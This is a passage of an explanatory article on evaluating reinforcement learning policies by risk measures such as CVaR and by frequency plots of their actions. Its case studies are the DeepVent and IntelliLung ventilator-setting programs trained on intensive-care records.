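# Judging reinforcement learning policies by the distribution of their behaviour, not only by expected return

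## What expected return leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation. Researchers usually rank policies by expected return, which is the average total reward. A policy with the highest average can still sometimes fail badly, or spend much of its time in conditions that no operator would accept.

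### States, actions, rewards and the average

For example, a controller might run the heater on a chemical reactor. Once a minute, it reads the temperature and pressure in the vessel (the state) and sets the heater somewhere between off and full power (the action). The reward for that minute is the value of the product formed minus the cost of the energy. A batch lasts two hours, so one episode has 120 steps, after which the operators empty the vessel and start again.

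The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$G=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

Two batches under the same policy rarely have the same return, because the feedstock varies, the sensors are noisy, and the heater does not deliver exactly the power requested. Expected return is the average of G over all the episodes that the policy could produce, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) illustrates this with three possible episodes, with returns of 5, 10 and −5. One policy has an estimated average return of 7.5 and another has an average of 0.5, because they produce the three episodes with different frequencies, but no single episode has either of these returns.

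### Two controllers with nearly the same mean

Suppose controller A returns 90 in every episode, while controller B returns 100 in 95% of episodes and −80 in the other 5%. B's mean return is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−80) = 91, so B ranks one point above A by expected return. But over the worst 5% of episodes, A averages 90 and B averages −80. If −80 represents a ruined batch and a damaged vessel, few plant managers would choose B.

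Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, describe a hypothetical kitchen robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%. A second robot cooks a decent breakfast every day, but expected return does not distinguish the two because it is the same for both. The problem is general because, as they point out, infinitely many return distributions share any given mean.

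Whether reporting the spread next to the mean reveals the difference between A and B depends on the measure of spread. The standard deviation of B's return is about 39, against zero for A. The interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, is zero for both, because both of B's percentiles are 100. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, prefer the interquartile range because it excludes the tails, so a few outliers do not distort it. They pair it with a separate measure of the worst outcomes, which it also excludes.

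### Quantiles and CVaR

The α-quantile of the return, $q_\alpha(G)$, is the smallest value x for which the probability of a return of x or less is at least α. In finance it is called value at risk. B's 5% quantile is −80, but its 10% quantile is 100, which is better than A's 90, so a ranking by the 10% quantile would put B first again. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, object to value at risk because it marks where the worst cases begin but does not measure how bad they are.

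Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages over those cases. For returns, where low is bad, it uses the lower tail:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}q_u(G)\,du$$

In practice this means taking the mean of the worst share α of episodes. For controller A this mean is 90 at every α. For B it is −80 at α = 0.05, 10 at α = 0.1 and 55 at α = 0.2. B matches A only at α = 0.9, where the "tail" includes nine tenths of all episodes.

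A common shortcut defines CVaR as the mean of all returns at or below the α-quantile, and Chan and colleagues write it this way. The shortcut is exact for continuous distributions, but it breaks down on B. At α = 0.1 the quantile is 100, every episode is at or below 100, and the shortcut gives 91 instead of 10. Acerbi and Tasche's formula removes the surplus probability. With their sign changed to suit returns, and q standing for the α-quantile, it reads

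$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}[G\,\mathbf 1\{G\le q\}]-q\,\big(P(G\le q)-\alpha\big)\Big)$$

which for B is (91 − 100 × 0.9) / 0.1 = 10. The point matters for safety work because many safety outcomes, such as collisions or minutes over a limit, are counts and come in lumps.

Many tasks also have a second signal, a cost that records undesirable events separately from the reward. In the reactor it could be 1 for each minute above the temperature limit and 0 otherwise. The total over one episode is the episodic cost C. High costs are bad, so CVaR for costs uses the upper tail:

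$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}q_u(C)\,du$$

In both formulas α is the share of worst episodes, so α = 0.1 means the worst tenth. Papers differ on this convention. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) uses the share of outcomes outside the tail, typically 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, so its 0.90 corresponds to α = 0.1 here.

The usual safety requirement is that the mean episodic cost stay within a budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example with a budget of 25. A policy has zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is only 10, but its average cost over the worst tenth of episodes, the CVaR at α = 0.1, is 100, four times the budget. They call a policy "tail-safe" only if this CVaR is within the budget. A tail-safe policy can still exceed the budget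 in individual episodes, as long as the average over the worst tenth does not.

### An old idea, and an objection to it

Risk criteria of this kind long predate deep reinforcement learning. In 1952, Markowitz proposed choosing investment portfolios by their variance. In 1972, Howard and Matheson added risk aversion to the mathematical model of states, actions and rewards that underlies reinforcement learning, in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. Jaquette (1976) observed in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* that criteria for such models had historically been risk-neutral, and proposed maximising an exponential utility instead. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) give an overview of the theory in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*.

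Neural networks can now learn the return distribution. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos argued in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that this distribution is fundamental to learning in general, and they trained a program on Atari games to approximate it. Learning the distribution does not by itself make a policy cautious. The distributional version of the standard game-playing algorithm still aims to maximise expected return, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes, so it would choose B even with a perfect model of both controllers.

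Some researchers reply that the problem is the reward. If −80 understates how bad a ruined batch is, they argue, the designer should lower the number until the mean ranks the policies correctly. Bisi (2022) discusses this objection in *Algorithms for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, where he reports it under the slogan "reward is not money". He leaves open whether a suitable reward always exists, but warns that finding it may require solving the risk-averse problem first.

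Bisi also gives a case in which rescoring each step cannot express a cautious preference. A debtor can either pay 1,000 dollars today or take a gamble. In the gamble, the debtor pays 1,000 dollars on each of 20 consecutive days with probability 0.0475, and otherwise pays nothing. The gamble costs 950 dollars on average, but a cautious person would pay today to avoid the chance of a 20,000-dollar bill. A designer could give any score to a day with a payment and any better score to a day without one, but the expected total would depend only on the expected number of paying days. That number is 1 for paying today and 0.95 for the gamble, so the gamble has the better expected total whatever the scores. The designer can express the cautious preference only if the state also records what the debtor has paid so far. Bisi's method enlarges the state for this purpose, so that ordinary algorithms can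 optimise a risk measure.

### Identical returns, different behaviour

A full histogram of returns can also be too little. It contains only what the reward records, and designers leave things out.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a room in which a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal. A separate performance score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where nothing can move it again. An experiment in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has the same structure. The agent earns 1 for entering the goal, and fragile green cells lie along the way. Every route that reaches the goal earns the same undiscounted return, whether it destroys the cells or leaves them alone, so the experimenters had to distinguish the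 routes by comparing the final pattern of green cells with the pattern that would have developed without any interference.

Sometimes the return even rises as the agent's behaviour gets worse. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses a gridworld in which an item on the path adds 5 to the visible reward and then randomises 90% of the agent's later actions. A plot of the agent's actions before and after the item would show this loss of control directly.

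The mathematics explains why such cases are easy to construct. *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines how often a policy visits each combination of state and action, with earlier visits counting for more. Averaged over starting states, this visitation distribution is

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big]$$

The factor (1 − γ) makes the frequencies add up to 1, so expected return is the average reward under these frequencies, divided by (1 − γ). If two state-action pairs have the same reward, a policy can shift visits from one to the other without changing its expected return. Equal visitation is a much stronger condition than equal expected return. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) proves that two policies with the same visitation distribution reach the same states and behave identically in all of them.

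### What to plot, and against what

An evaluator can therefore draw four different histograms for one policy, and each has its own blind spot.

| Quantity | One data point | In the reactor | What the plot omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | One episode | Profit of a batch | How the policy earned it |
| Episodic cost | One episode | Minutes above the limit in a batch | Harms outside the cost signal |
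| Action | One time step | Heater setting in a given minute | The state in which the policy chose it |
| State | One time step | Temperature in a given minute | Which batch the bad minutes belong to |

The action plot omits the state in which each action is taken, and this omission is serious. Two controllers may both run the heater at full power for 30 minutes in each batch, one while the vessel is cold and the other when it is already close to its limit. Their marginal action distributions are identical, and only the conditional distribution of heater settings given the temperature separates them. The state plot can also mislead, because it doesn't show how time above the limit is spread across batches. If batches last 120 minutes and the vessel is above its limit in 5% of all minutes, it may be above the limit for six minutes in every batch or for the whole of one batch in twenty. The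 mean is six minutes per batch in both cases, but the worst 5% of batches average six minutes above the limit in the first case and 120 in the second.

A histogram also needs a reference for comparison. The simplest is a fixed safe region, a set of actions or states classed as acceptable by expert judgement, rules or a calculation. The evaluator shades this region on the plot and counts the share of points inside. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) shows how to turn this into a formal constraint that the probability of being in an error region must not exceed a chosen limit. With a fixed region, a temperature one degree over the limit counts the same as one fifty degrees over, unless someone also records the size of the excess. Staying inside the region also doesn't prove that a policy is competent, since a heater that never switches on won't overheat the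 vessel but won't make any product.

For many decisions, nobody can draw the region in advance. The right drug dose, for instance, differs from patient to patient. The evaluator can then compare the policy with a reference policy, usually that of the people or control system that produced the data. To do this, the evaluator checks whether the new policy's actions, in the states where it takes them, fall within the support of the data. A coverage score summarizes the result in one number. Past practice is an imperfect standard, though, because the policies that produced the data may themselves have broken the constraints, a case Le and colleagues allow for.

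A tail budget, such as Tetteh and Fleming's limit on the worst tenth of episodes, applies to episode totals. It catches concentrated failures that a count of time steps dilutes, provided the cost signal registers them.

### Episodes, training runs and time steps

"Variability" has several meanings in this literature, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions. Suppose engineers train a controller 20 times from different random starting points. Nineteen of the resulting policies return 100 in every episode, and one returns −80 in every episode. Their pooled returns have exactly the same histogram as controller B's. The engineers can test these 20 policies, discard the bad one and deploy any of the others, but they can't remove controller B's failures this way, because every copy of it fails in one episode out of twenty.

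Chan and colleagues measure variation across training runs separately from variation across repeated episodes of one fixed policy. They also measure variation "across time", meaning ups and downs in performance during training, not across the steps within an episode. In their tests on simulated robots and 60 Atari games, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) also separates runs from episodes, using the interquartile range for differences between runs and CVaR for the episodes of each trained policy. The spread over a policy's own episodes is the relevant figure for someone about to deploy it.

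Rewards can also vary between time steps even when the return is the same in every episode. One reactor controller earns 1 every minute, while another alternates between 0 and 2. Both earn exactly 120 in every batch, so neither return varies between episodes. Bisi studies reward volatility, the variance of the single-step reward under the visitation frequencies, and proves that keeping it low also limits the variance of the return. The converse fails because the alternating controller has a constant return but volatile rewards.

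### Judging a policy from recorded data

All these plots are easy to draw in a simulator, where a policy can run for thousands of episodes. A hospital cannot try an untested dosing rule on patients to see its worst tenth of outcomes, and a plant operator has similar reasons not to experiment. But both usually have years of records. Le and colleagues mention existing driving data and power-grid control as other examples of this situation.

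Off-policy evaluation uses data collected by one policy, the behaviour policy, to estimate how a new one, the evaluation policy, would perform. In *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, Chandak, Niekum and colleagues call it essential wherever live experiments are costly or dangerous. Some methods give each recorded episode an importance weight based on how much more likely it would be under the evaluation policy than under the behaviour policy. The resulting estimates are unbiased but often very noisy. Direct methods fit a predictive model to the data, which reduces the noise but can introduce bias. Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches.

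Fitted Q-evaluation, or FQE, is a direct method that Le and colleagues introduced. It learns a function Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the evaluation policy π from then on. The data are transitions: a state $s_i$, the recorded action $a_i$, the reward $r_i$ and the next state $s'_i$. Starting from an arbitrary $Q_0$, round k computes a target for every transition,

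$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\,Q_{k-1}\big(s'_i,\pi(s'_i)\big)$$

and fits $Q_k$ by ordinary regression to predict $y_i$ from $(s_i,a_i)$. If $Q_0$ is zero everywhere, the first round predicts the immediate reward, the second looks two steps ahead, and so on. After the last round, the average of $Q_K(s,\pi(s))$ over starting states is the estimated expected return. The clinician's or operator's action enters only as an input to the regression, whereas the target contains the action that π would choose next.

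FQE estimates an expected return, so it misses the same information as the mean. A perfect FQE estimate would be 90 for controller A and 91 for controller B. Le and colleagues also apply FQE to constraint costs instead of the main objective, which estimates the average violation but gives no information about the tail.

FQE's other weakness comes from the term $\pi(s'_i)$. When the new policy picks an action that rarely or never occurs in the records, the regression has to extrapolate, and the error passes into the next round's targets. Chandak and colleagues explicitly assume, for their own method based on importance weights, that the behaviour policy gives sufficient probability to every action the new policy might take. FQE does not check for this, so a policy that recommends pressures or doses no clinician ever used still receives a score, which can be high.

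## Ventilator settings plotted against clinical safe ranges: DeepVent, 2022

A mechanical ventilator moves air in and out of the lungs of a patient who can't breathe well enough alone. Poor settings can injure the lungs, weaken the diaphragm or deliver a toxic amount of oxygen, and the best settings vary between patients. In 2022 a team at McGill University in Montreal built DeepVent, a program that learns from hospital records to recommend ventilator settings. *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2023) compared DeepVent with physicians and with a more conventional learner. The conventional learner had the highest estimated return, but histograms of its choices showed that it recommended dangerous settings.

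### The task

The records come from MIMIC-III, a public database of 61,532 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The team divided the first 72 hours of each patient's ventilation into four-hour windows, so a full episode has 18 decisions. The state consists of 36 variables, including age, heart rate, blood tests and fluids. The action is a choice of three ventilator settings, each divided into seven bins. DeepVent follows the design of VentAI, a program that Peine, Hallawa and colleagues described in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (2021). They list the bins as follows:

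| Setting | What it controls | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume, in ml per kg of ideal body weight | Air moved with each breath | Six bins, each 2.5 wide, from 0 to 15, and one for anything over 15 |
| PEEP (positive end-expiratory pressure), in cmH2O | Pressure left in the lungs after breathing out | One bin for 0–5, five bins, each 2 wide, from 5 to 15, and one for anything over 15 |
| FiO2 (fraction of inspired oxygen), in % | Oxygen in the air supplied | Six bins, each 5 wide, from 25 to 55, and one for anything over 55 |

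This gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 possible actions in each window.

At the end of an episode the reward is +1 if the patient was still alive after 90 days and −1 if not. During training, DeepVent also received a small reward in each window for improvement in a modified APACHE II score, a standard measure of how ill an intensive-care patient is. (The published formula has the sign the wrong way round for this purpose, because higher scores mean sicker patients. Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2024), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment*, reverse it when they reuse the reward.)

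### Two ways of learning from the records

Both learners estimate Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s, and recommend the action with the highest estimate. In ordinary Q-learning, the target for each recorded transition is

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The estimates are noisy, and taking the maximum favours those that are too high by chance. The conventional learner, a double deep Q-network (DDQN), reduces this bias by using one neural network to pick the next action and another to score it.

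DeepVent uses conservative Q-learning, or CQL, which adds a penalty to the usual training error. In the form that Kondrup and colleagues describe, the penalty is

$$\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim A}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

where D is the set of records, A is the set of all actions and λ is a weight, 0.1 in DeepVent. Minimising the first term pushes down the estimates for all actions. The second term pushes the estimates for recorded actions back up. An action that physicians never took in similar states gets only the downward push, so it must look much better than the recorded alternatives before the program will recommend it.

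*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which introduced the method, proves that a policy's expected value under the learned function is a lower bound on its true value. The guarantee applies only to this average, so the learned value of a single common action can still be too high. But the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that the method tends to underestimate values too much.

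### The estimated returns

Kondrup and colleagues scored the learned policies with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), using only the reward for survival. For the physicians, they averaged the returns in the records, which gave 0.502. Behaviour cloning, a network trained to predict what the physician would do, scored 0.572. DeepVent scored 0.743, or 0.729 when trained without the APACHE II reward.

These returns are easier to judge as survival rates. If a share p of patients survive, the average return without discounting is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The physicians' 0.502 then corresponds to 75% survival and DeepVent's 0.743 to 87%. On these estimates, DeepVent would cut deaths within 90 days by about half, which is a very large effect to expect from three ventilator settings.

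Behaviour cloning's score is another reason for caution, because the policy only imitates the physicians yet scores 0.07 above them. It may do better by smoothing out individual physicians' odd choices. But the physicians' figure is an average of actual outcomes and the cloned policy's is an FQE estimate, so the gap could also be an error in the method. An earlier, shorter paper by the same team, *Deep Conservative Reinforcement Learning for Personalization of Mechanical Ventilation Treatment*, gave an estimate of 0.797 for DeepVent, with the physicians at the same 0.502. DeepVent's estimate has since fallen by 0.054, many times the reported standard errors, which are below 0.01.

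Both learners trained with a discount factor of γ = 0.75, which would reduce a reward at the end of a full 18-window episode to 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.008, of its value at the start. Average returns of 0.5 and above are hard to reconcile with that, so the evaluation probably used a factor much closer to 1. If so, FQE scored the policies on long-term survival, although their training gave most weight to rewards in the next few windows.

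DDQN is not in this list of scores because Kondrup and colleagues plot its FQE value separately. That value is above 1, which is impossible because no patient in the records has a return above 1. Someone choosing a policy only by its estimated value would still have chosen DDQN.

### Building and reading the frequency plots

The team then compared the settings themselves. An evaluator can draw this kind of plot in five steps:

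1. Take the patient's state in every four-hour window of the evaluation records.
2. Note which bin the physician chose for each of the three settings.
3. Give the same state to each learned policy and note the bins it recommends.
4. For one setting at a time, count how often each policy used each of the seven bins.
5. Convert the counts to percentages, draw the bars for all policies side by side, and mark the range that clinical evidence supports.

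The first thing to check in the plot is how much of each policy's histogram lies inside the marked range. The outermost bins come next, because a small bar far outside the range can matter more than a moderate difference in the middle.

Kondrup and colleagues take 4–8 ml/kg as the usual best range for tidal volume. Most of DeepVent's choices were between 2.5 and 7.5 ml/kg, and it chose 5–7.5 ml/kg most often. DDQN often chose volumes above 15 ml/kg, nearly twice the upper limit. Physicians rarely use volumes that high, and studies link them to lung injury and death.

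Kondrup and colleagues compare PEEP settings with the common practice of starting at 5 cmH2O. DeepVent mostly chose 0–5 cmH2O, as the physicians often did, while DDQN chose values across the whole range up to 15 cmH2O. High PEEP is associated with inflammation and with collapsed lungs caused by air leaking into the chest. For FiO2, the comparison is mainly with the physicians' choices. DeepVent favoured the same ranges as the physicians, 35–50% and above 55%, but DDQN often chose levels the physicians seldom used.

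All the states in these plots come from patients whom physicians were treating, so the plots show what DDQN would recommend at one moment in that treatment. They don't show what it would recommend after a day of its own settings, when the patient might be in a condition that the records don't contain.

### Why the unsafe policy got the highest estimate

Suppose that in some state the physicians always chose the same action, with a true value of 0.6, and that 300 other actions have no records. The network still estimates a value for each of the 300. If these estimates scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest will average close to 1.4. A policy that picks the highest estimate will choose that unrecorded action over the one the physicians chose.

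A program that learns only from fixed records can't correct an inflated estimate by trying the action and getting a poor result. The inflated value also enters the target for the previous window, so the error spreads backwards through the episode. DDQN's second network offers limited protection because it learns from the same records, with the same gaps.

There are very few records of high tidal volumes. In the test data that Peine and colleagues drew from the same database, clinicians chose more than 15 ml/kg in 131 of 36,225 decisions. These are the evidence for 49 combinations of PEEP and FiO2 at these volumes, in patients with all kinds of conditions.

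FQE has to extrapolate too. If DDQN chooses 16 ml/kg, FQE must guess the result from the same few records.

DDQN may also have recommended aggressive settings because the patients who received them happened to survive. In *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this risk for learners trained on narrow and biased data. It could well contribute, but it can't explain an estimate above 1, because even a group in which everyone survived would average at most 1. At least part of DDQN's estimate must come from extrapolation. Kondrup and colleagues say only that overestimation may be the cause of the unsafe recommendations. Separate estimates for high and normal tidal volumes would have tested this more directly.

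The limit of 1 is useful, but it catches only extreme errors. A policy with a true value of 0.3 and an estimate of 0.9 would pass. No policy can actually reach 1, because no choice of ventilator settings can save every patient. DeepVent's estimate of 0.743 is therefore possible, but it may still be inaccurate. The frequency plots give it some support, because they show that DeepVent mostly chose settings that are common in the records.

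### The test on outlier patients

If sparse data cause the overestimation, it should be worse for unusual patients. The team classed a patient as an outlier if at least one state variable was in the top or bottom 1% at the start of ventilation. About 25% of patients were outliers.

DDQN's average estimate was above 1 for ordinary patients and higher still for outliers, while DeepVent's stayed below 1 and barely changed between the two groups. Yu and colleagues later repeated the comparison with different data and four learners, and again only DDQN's estimate exceeded the limit.

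One extreme potassium reading is enough to make an otherwise typical patient count as out-of-distribution, so the test is milder than the term suggests. It also selects for unusual states, whereas DDQN's main problem is unusual actions.

Kondrup and colleagues repeated DeepVent's frequency plots for the outliers and found nearly the same pattern, with PEEP mostly at 0–5 cmH2O and tidal volume at 5–7.5 ml/kg. They take this as evidence of safety, and it does show that DeepVent avoids extreme settings for unusual patients. But some of those patients may need unusual settings, and a policy that ignored the patient altogether would produce the same histogram in both groups.

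### Bins that do not match the safe range

The limits of the 4–8 ml/kg range fall within two of the tidal-volume bins, 2.5–5 and 7.5–10, so choices in those bins may be inside or outside the range. Choices in the 5–7.5 bin are all inside it.

We can work out the size of this problem for VentAI because Peine and colleagues give the difference between its choices and the clinicians' as both a count and a percentage. For example, VentAI chose the 7.5–10 bin 11,415 fewer times than the clinicians did, a difference of 50.8%, so the clinicians must have chosen it about 22,470 times, or in 62% of decisions. The same arithmetic gives the shares for the other bins.

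| Tidal volume (ml/kg) | Clinicians | VentAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5–5 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 5–7.5 | 17% | 52% |
| 7.5–10 | 62% | 31% |
| 10–12.5 | 17% | 8% |
| Over 12.5 | 2% | 0.3% |

The clinicians' share inside 4–8 ml/kg could be from 17%, if only the middle bin counts, to 79%, if both neighbouring bins count in full. VentAI's could be from 52% to 89%. VentAI probably does better, but the ranges overlap, so the histogram can't prove it. Narrower bins, or bins with edges at 4 and 8, would settle the question.

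The open-ended top bins cause a similar problem. An FiO2 "above 55%" may mean 60% or pure oxygen. DeepVent and the physicians both chose this bin often, but the plot can't show whether they would have set the same level.

### Combinations and sequences

The three separate histograms have 21 bars in total, but the policy chooses among 343 combinations of settings, and the histograms don't show which settings occur together. For example, one policy might set high PEEP and high FiO2 for half of its patients and low levels of both for the rest. Another might set high PEEP with low FiO2 for half, and low PEEP with high FiO2 for the rest. Their PEEP and FiO2 histograms would be identical, but their patients would receive quite different treatment.

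Some combinations of settings never occur in practice. *Methodology for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Mechanical Ventilation* (2024) used a coarser grid with 196 possible combinations of three settings and found only 164 of them in its data. A policy could choose one of the missing 32 even though each setting looked ordinary on its own. Peine and colleagues avoid part of this problem by plotting VentAI's choices in three dimensions, with all 343 combinations shown separately. Even a joint plot leaves out the patient's condition. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, criticise DeepVent's plots for omitting both the combinations of settings and the patient's condition.

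The plots also do not show the order of the choices. A policy that alternates between two tidal volumes every four hours can have the same histogram as one that changes once, halfway through. This could matter for DeepVent, because its 36 state variables do not include the current ventilator settings. Peine and colleagues counted changes separately. In one of their two example patients, clinicians changed the settings 5 times in 72 hours and VentAI recommended 25 changes.

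### Whose safe range?

The reference ranges for tidal volume in the DeepVent study are based on clinical research. Those for FiO2 are based largely on what physicians at one Boston hospital did between 2001 and 2012, and those for PEEP are based on a mixture of the two.

Peine and colleagues report that clinicians at the Boston hospital in MIMIC-III used an average tidal volume of 8.3 ml/kg, which is above the 4–8 ml/kg range supported by research. A policy that matched these clinicians exactly would therefore look safe when compared with them but fail if the range were applied strictly. In the second database, which has 2014–2015 records from many intensive-care units, the average was 7.5 ml/kg. Peine and colleagues expect clinicians in newer data to be closer to VentAI's choices, because applying the findings of the major ventilation trials has since become routine.

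PEEP has no generally accepted safe range. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (2024) notes that experts disagree on the best values for PEEP and FiO2. Too little PEEP may let the lung collapse, and too much can reduce the blood the heart pumps. VentAI chose 0–5 cmH2O 27% less often than clinicians did, and its developers count this in its favour. But DeepVent, which learned from the same database, chose that range most of the time, and its developers call this safe. Intensive-care doctors in Aachen, Germany, often use 9–13 cmH2O, as Yu and colleagues report, so some settings that look unsafe on the Boston plot would be routine there.

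DDQN still looks unsafe despite these doubts, because no reference range in the study would justify frequent tidal volumes above 15 ml/kg. The plots are useful for detecting a badly wrong policy, but they are much weaker evidence that DeepVent is safe or that it would treat patients better than physicians do.

### Later work on the same task

Kondrup and colleagues acknowledged that their results were estimates and called for tests in simulators or clinics. They expected DeepVent to advise physicians at first and later to run ventilators automatically. But when Yu and colleagues later ran DeepVent on simulated patients, it met their safety limits less often than the clinicians' settings did, even though its FQE score was much higher.

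Eghbali and colleagues kept DeepVent's task but changed how the program chooses an action. Their program estimates how likely a clinician would be to take each action in the patient's state, discards actions whose likelihood is below a calibrated threshold, and chooses the remaining action with the highest estimated value. This prevents the program from choosing an action that clinicians almost never take just because its value was overestimated.

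Volkers, Smit and Krijthe, in *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, examined how many patients an estimate depends on. They simplified the task to a single setting, the driving pressure, and used importance weights instead of FQE. For one policy with a high estimated return, two of the 1,457 test patients carried 71% of the total weight (46% and 25%). A standard formula for the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is patient i's share of the weight, gives fewer than four patients. They also trained policies that stayed closer to the clinicians' behaviour, which made the estimates more reliable, but they found none that consistently outperformed the clinicians.

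## Measuring whether a policy stays within recorded practice: IntelliLung, 2025

Kondrup and colleagues' histograms for DeepVent pool all patients, but clinicians choose each setting for a particular patient and in combination with the other settings. Yousuf and colleagues, who raised this objection, work on IntelliLung, an EU-funded project to build a program that advises intensive-care staff on ventilator settings. In 2025 they proposed a coverage score, which measures how closely a policy's choices match what clinicians did for similar patients. Of the three policies they trained, the one with the highest estimated value had the worst coverage.

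### Identical histograms, opposite treatment

Suppose an intensive-care unit treats equal numbers of two types of patient, A and B. Clinicians give type A a tidal volume of 6 ml/kg and type B 8 ml/kg. A learned policy swaps the two volumes. Half of its choices are still 6 and half are 8, so its histogram is identical to the clinicians', even though no clinician ever chose those volumes for those types of patient. Shading the safe range of 4–8 ml/kg on the plot would not reveal the swap either, because both volumes lie inside it.

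If the clinicians depart from their rule in 1% of cases, the pair (A, 6) has a probability of 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 in the records, and the pair (A, 8) has a probability of 0.005. The coverage score replaces the clinician's choice with the policy's for every patient and averages the natural logarithm of the resulting pairs' probabilities.

| Policy | Patients given 6 ml/kg | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
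| Always follows the clinicians' rule | 50% | −0.70 |
| The clinicians themselves | 50% | −0.75 |
| Gives everyone 6 ml/kg | 100% | −3.00 |
| Swaps the doses | 50% | −5.30 |

An evaluator with only the histogram would object to the policy that gives everyone 6 ml/kg, which treats half the patients as the clinicians usually do, but would accept the swapped policy, which treats none of them that way. A policy that always follows the clinicians' usual rule has slightly better coverage than the clinicians themselves, because they sometimes depart from it.

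### How the score works

Real patients do not come in two types. The IntelliLung records describe each patient by about 25 variables, such as blood pressure, oxygen saturation and age, and almost no exact combination of values occurs twice. The team therefore used a neural network to estimate how likely each combination is:

1. Take every recorded pair of a patient's state s and the clinician's action a.
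2. Train an autoencoder on these pairs. This is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. For each numerical quantity, its output is a normal distribution with a mean and a spread, and training makes the recorded values as likely as possible under these distributions.
3. In each recorded state, replace the clinician's action with the policy's action π(s), and run the new pair through the network.
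4. Average the log-likelihood over all the states.

In symbols, with D for the records and θ for the trained network, the score is

$$d^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\big[\log p_\theta(s,\pi(s))\big]$$

A higher score means the policy's actions are more typical of the records. The formula uses the joint probability of state and action, but with an exact probability model, differences in score between policies depend only on their actions. The logarithm splits into log p(s) + log p(π(s) | s), and the first term is the same for every policy because the states come from the same records.

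The score can fall very steeply. If the network predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for one setting, a choice x has the log-likelihood

$$-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\log\sigma-\tfrac12\log 2\pi$$

Suppose the network expects 6 ml/kg for a patient, with σ = 0.5. A choice of 6 then scores −0.2 and a choice of 8 scores −8.2. If σ is 0.25, the same two choices score 0.5 and −31.5. (Scores can be positive because a probability density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.)

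In the team's code, the autoencoder receives the action as part of its input and then reconstructs it. If it learns to do this well, it may reproduce an unusual action accurately and give it a high likelihood. The score is therefore closer to a reconstruction error than to the probability that a clinician would choose this action for this patient. A network that predicted the action from the state alone wouldn't have this problem.

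### Six settings and three learners

The team combined three public databases, MIMIC-IV, eICU and HiRID, which cover hospitals in the United States and Europe. Together they contain 12,572 patients and 1,252,505 hours of ventilation, or about 100 hours per patient. The team divided the records into one-hour steps and kept 20% of them for testing, with no patient in both sets.

At each step the policy chooses six settings: tidal volume, PEEP and FiO2, as in DeepVent, plus respiratory rate, driving pressure and ventilation mode. Yousuf, Li and colleagues write in the March 2026 version of the study, *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions*, that earlier programs handled only two or three settings.

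The reward also differs from DeepVent's. It combines ventilator-free days, which reward both survival and a short time on the machine, with a bonus for keeping the patient's own measurements in safe ranges. The team checked whether the learned values reflected this bonus. An episode's average value had a correlation of 0.37 with its safe-range bonus when the reward included ventilator-free days, but only 0.04 when the team used survival instead. A high estimated value in this study is therefore only weak evidence of safety.

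The three learners differ in how firmly they keep to the records:

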